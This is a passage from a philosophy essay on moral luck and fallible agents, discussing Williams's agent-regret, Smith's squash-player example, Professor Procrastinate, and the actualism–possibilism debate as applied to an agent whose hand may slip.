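If we blame the nurse for her slip, we blame her partly for bad luck. Another nurse may be just as careful and just as prone to slips, but happen not to slip that day. A third may press the wrong key but have a colleague who notices before the pump starts. *Moral Luck* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge someone morally even though much of what we are judging depends on factors beyond their control. Moral luck seems to conflict with the principle that we can judge people morally only for what they control.

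The third nurse's case is an example of resultant luck, or luck in how things turn out. In a standard example, which goes back to Nagel's *Moral luck* (1976), two otherwise conscientious people forget to have their brakes checked. The brakes fail on both cars, but only one driver finds a child in the way. If it is right to judge that driver more harshly, resultant moral luck exists. Both drivers made the same lapse, so the lapse can't justify judging them differently. Someone who thinks we should judge people only for what they control will have to judge all three nurses alike, and will probably find Prichard's view attractive.

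Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels terrible in a way that a bystander would not, because he is the one who did it. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, and thought we would have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily.

The driver can feel this way without having breached any duty, so the nurse's distress doesn't prove that she acted wrongly, and a follower of Prichard can call it agent-regret too. But the driver made no mistake in driving and is like an agent that presses green and loses 100 because of a fault in the wiring, whereas the nurse pressed a key she did not mean to press. Her act was a mistake by the standard of her own intention. Agent-regret can explain why she feels bad, but not why she is correct to say that she pressed the wrong key.

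### The squash player

People also have to decide what to do before they slip, and they shouldn't always do what a flawless agent would do. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) describes an example that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson, in which a player loses a game of squash so badly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walks over, she won't be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent.

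Smith argues that we should treat the ideal agent as an adviser rather than an example. If we treat it as an example, the player should do what her fully rational self would do, which is to shake hands. If we treat it as an adviser, she should do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual state, which is to leave the court and calm down.

Slips seem to support him. If an agent at the panel hits red 5 per cent of the time, a good adviser would tell it to reach for blue, although an agent with a steady hand would reach for green. Unlike an agent that never slips, a fallible agent also has reasons to practise, slow down, or ask someone to check its work.

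In *The Concept of 'Rationality' in the Practical Sphere*, García Duque (2019) objects that if the player is calm enough to deliberate, nothing prevents him from shaking hands, so the adviser may as well recommend it. After all, we teach players good sportsmanship and expect them to control themselves. This is a fair challenge to the squash example, which depends on the player being unable to control himself. But it doesn't apply to an unsteady hand, because deliberation won't steady it.

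Even so, an adviser can't treat every flaw as fixed. In an example from Williams that Tubert discusses, someone wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that contains petrol. A good adviser would correct this mistake instead of planning around it. Tubert proposes that the adviser should take as given the person's capabilities and any desires that don't depend on other desires. The adviser would therefore accept the wish for a gin and tonic, but not the wish to drink from this glass. An unsteady hand limits what a person is capable of, so the adviser should take it as given too.

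We can also keep the ideal agent as an example if we give it the same unsteady hand. This wouldn't work for the squash player, because someone who can't stop herself from hitting her opponent isn't fully rational. But an unsteady hand isn't irrational, unless we follow Selten in saying that absolutely rational players never make mistakes. A fully rational agent that hits red 5 per cent of the time would reach for blue, which is what the adviser would recommend.

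### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes the loss of control comes much later than the choice. The best-known case is Professor Procrastinate, from Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, although Holly Smith had published an earlier version in 1978. As Chung (2019), in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, retells it, the professor receives an invitation to review a book and is the best person to do it. It would be best if he said yes and wrote the review. However, if he said yes, he would keep putting it off and never write it. Nobody else would review the book either, which would be the worst outcome. (Hedden's professor, who expects to procrastinate over an article, is in much the same position.)

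Suppose someone is asked to write a review, but wouldn't write it if he said yes. Actualists think he should say no, because what matters is what he would do after saying yes. Possibilists think he should say yes, because he could still write the review, and saying yes and then writing it is the best course of action open to him.

*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the main objections to each view. According to possibilism, the professor should say yes even if this would lead to disaster, but a friend who knew him well would advise him to say no. Possibilists reply that the best advice isn't always true. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If hundreds of lives depend on him turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right.

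The main objection to actualism is that it lets people avoid a duty simply because they are disposed to neglect it. It can also require terrible acts. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, even though he could refrain from killing on both days. Standard versions of actualism imply that he ought to kill one person today.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they accept part of the possibilist view. If the options are saying yes and saying no, they think the professor ought to say no. If the options are whole courses of action, they think he ought to say yes and write the review. He can't do both, but the post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their argument that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he said yes and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write it, so he would no longer have a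 duty to say no. So he ought to say yes and write the review, but it isn't true that he ought to say yes. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

Timmerman avoids this by distinguishing a moral "ought" from a practical one. The practical "ought" takes people's shortcomings into account, and may require someone to do something wrong now to stop themselves from doing something worse later.

### Self-control and unsteady hands

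Professor Procrastinate and the squash player lack self-control, but their hands don't slip. This difference matters because actualists and possibilists disagree about acts that a person could do but wouldn't. Under the definition in PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics*, a person could do something if an available schedule of intentions would lead them to do it. The professor could write the review, because he would write it if he kept intending to. The agent at the panel can intend to press green throughout and still hit red, so no schedule of intentions guarantees that it presses green.

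As a result, the two sides can agree about trembles even though they disagree about the professor. Suppose writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing is worth 0, and he has an even chance of writing it if he accepts. An actualist who reasons with probabilities would value accepting at 5 and tell him to decline. A possibilist would still tell him to accept, because whether he writes the review is up to him. But an agent whose hand may tremble has no control over the 5 per cent chance of hitting red. Michael Zimmerman, a leading possibilist, says that what matters is what a person can control, and a possibilist who agrees with him can recommend blue too.

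Another of Holly Smith's examples shows what goes wrong if we treat too many faults as fixed. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes illegally, and she won't accelerate whether or not she does. Since she is going to change lanes, she should accelerate, because this would disrupt traffic less. Since she isn't going to accelerate, she should stay in her lane. But if she does both, she will hit the truck.

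Each piece of advice takes one of her faults as given, although she could correct both at once. Philosophers called securitists therefore take as given only what the agent can't now control. On their view, the professor should decline if nothing he decides today would get him to write the review, but accept if a firm resolution today would be enough. An agent can sometimes make a slip less likely by slowing down but can't rule it out by resolving not to slip, so the securitist should take the remaining chance as given.

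The complaint that actualism excuses people too easily has much less force when the agent trembles, because an agent that reaches for blue because of an unsteady hand isn't using a vice as an excuse. Jackson and Pargetter's solution to the professor's conflicting duties doesn't apply to trembles either. The professor can fulfil all his duties by deciding to write the review and writing it, but if the agent at the panel has a duty to press green, no decision can guarantee that it will.

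Jackson and Pargetter insist that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything they ought to do. A duty to press green meets this condition, because the agent is able to press green and usually does when it tries. It fails only the stricter condition that people must always be able to guarantee that they do their duty. Someone who accepts the stricter condition has a good reason to agree with Prichard that the nurse's duty was only to try, while someone who accepts only the weaker one can say that she had a duty to give the right dose and accidentally failed to do so.
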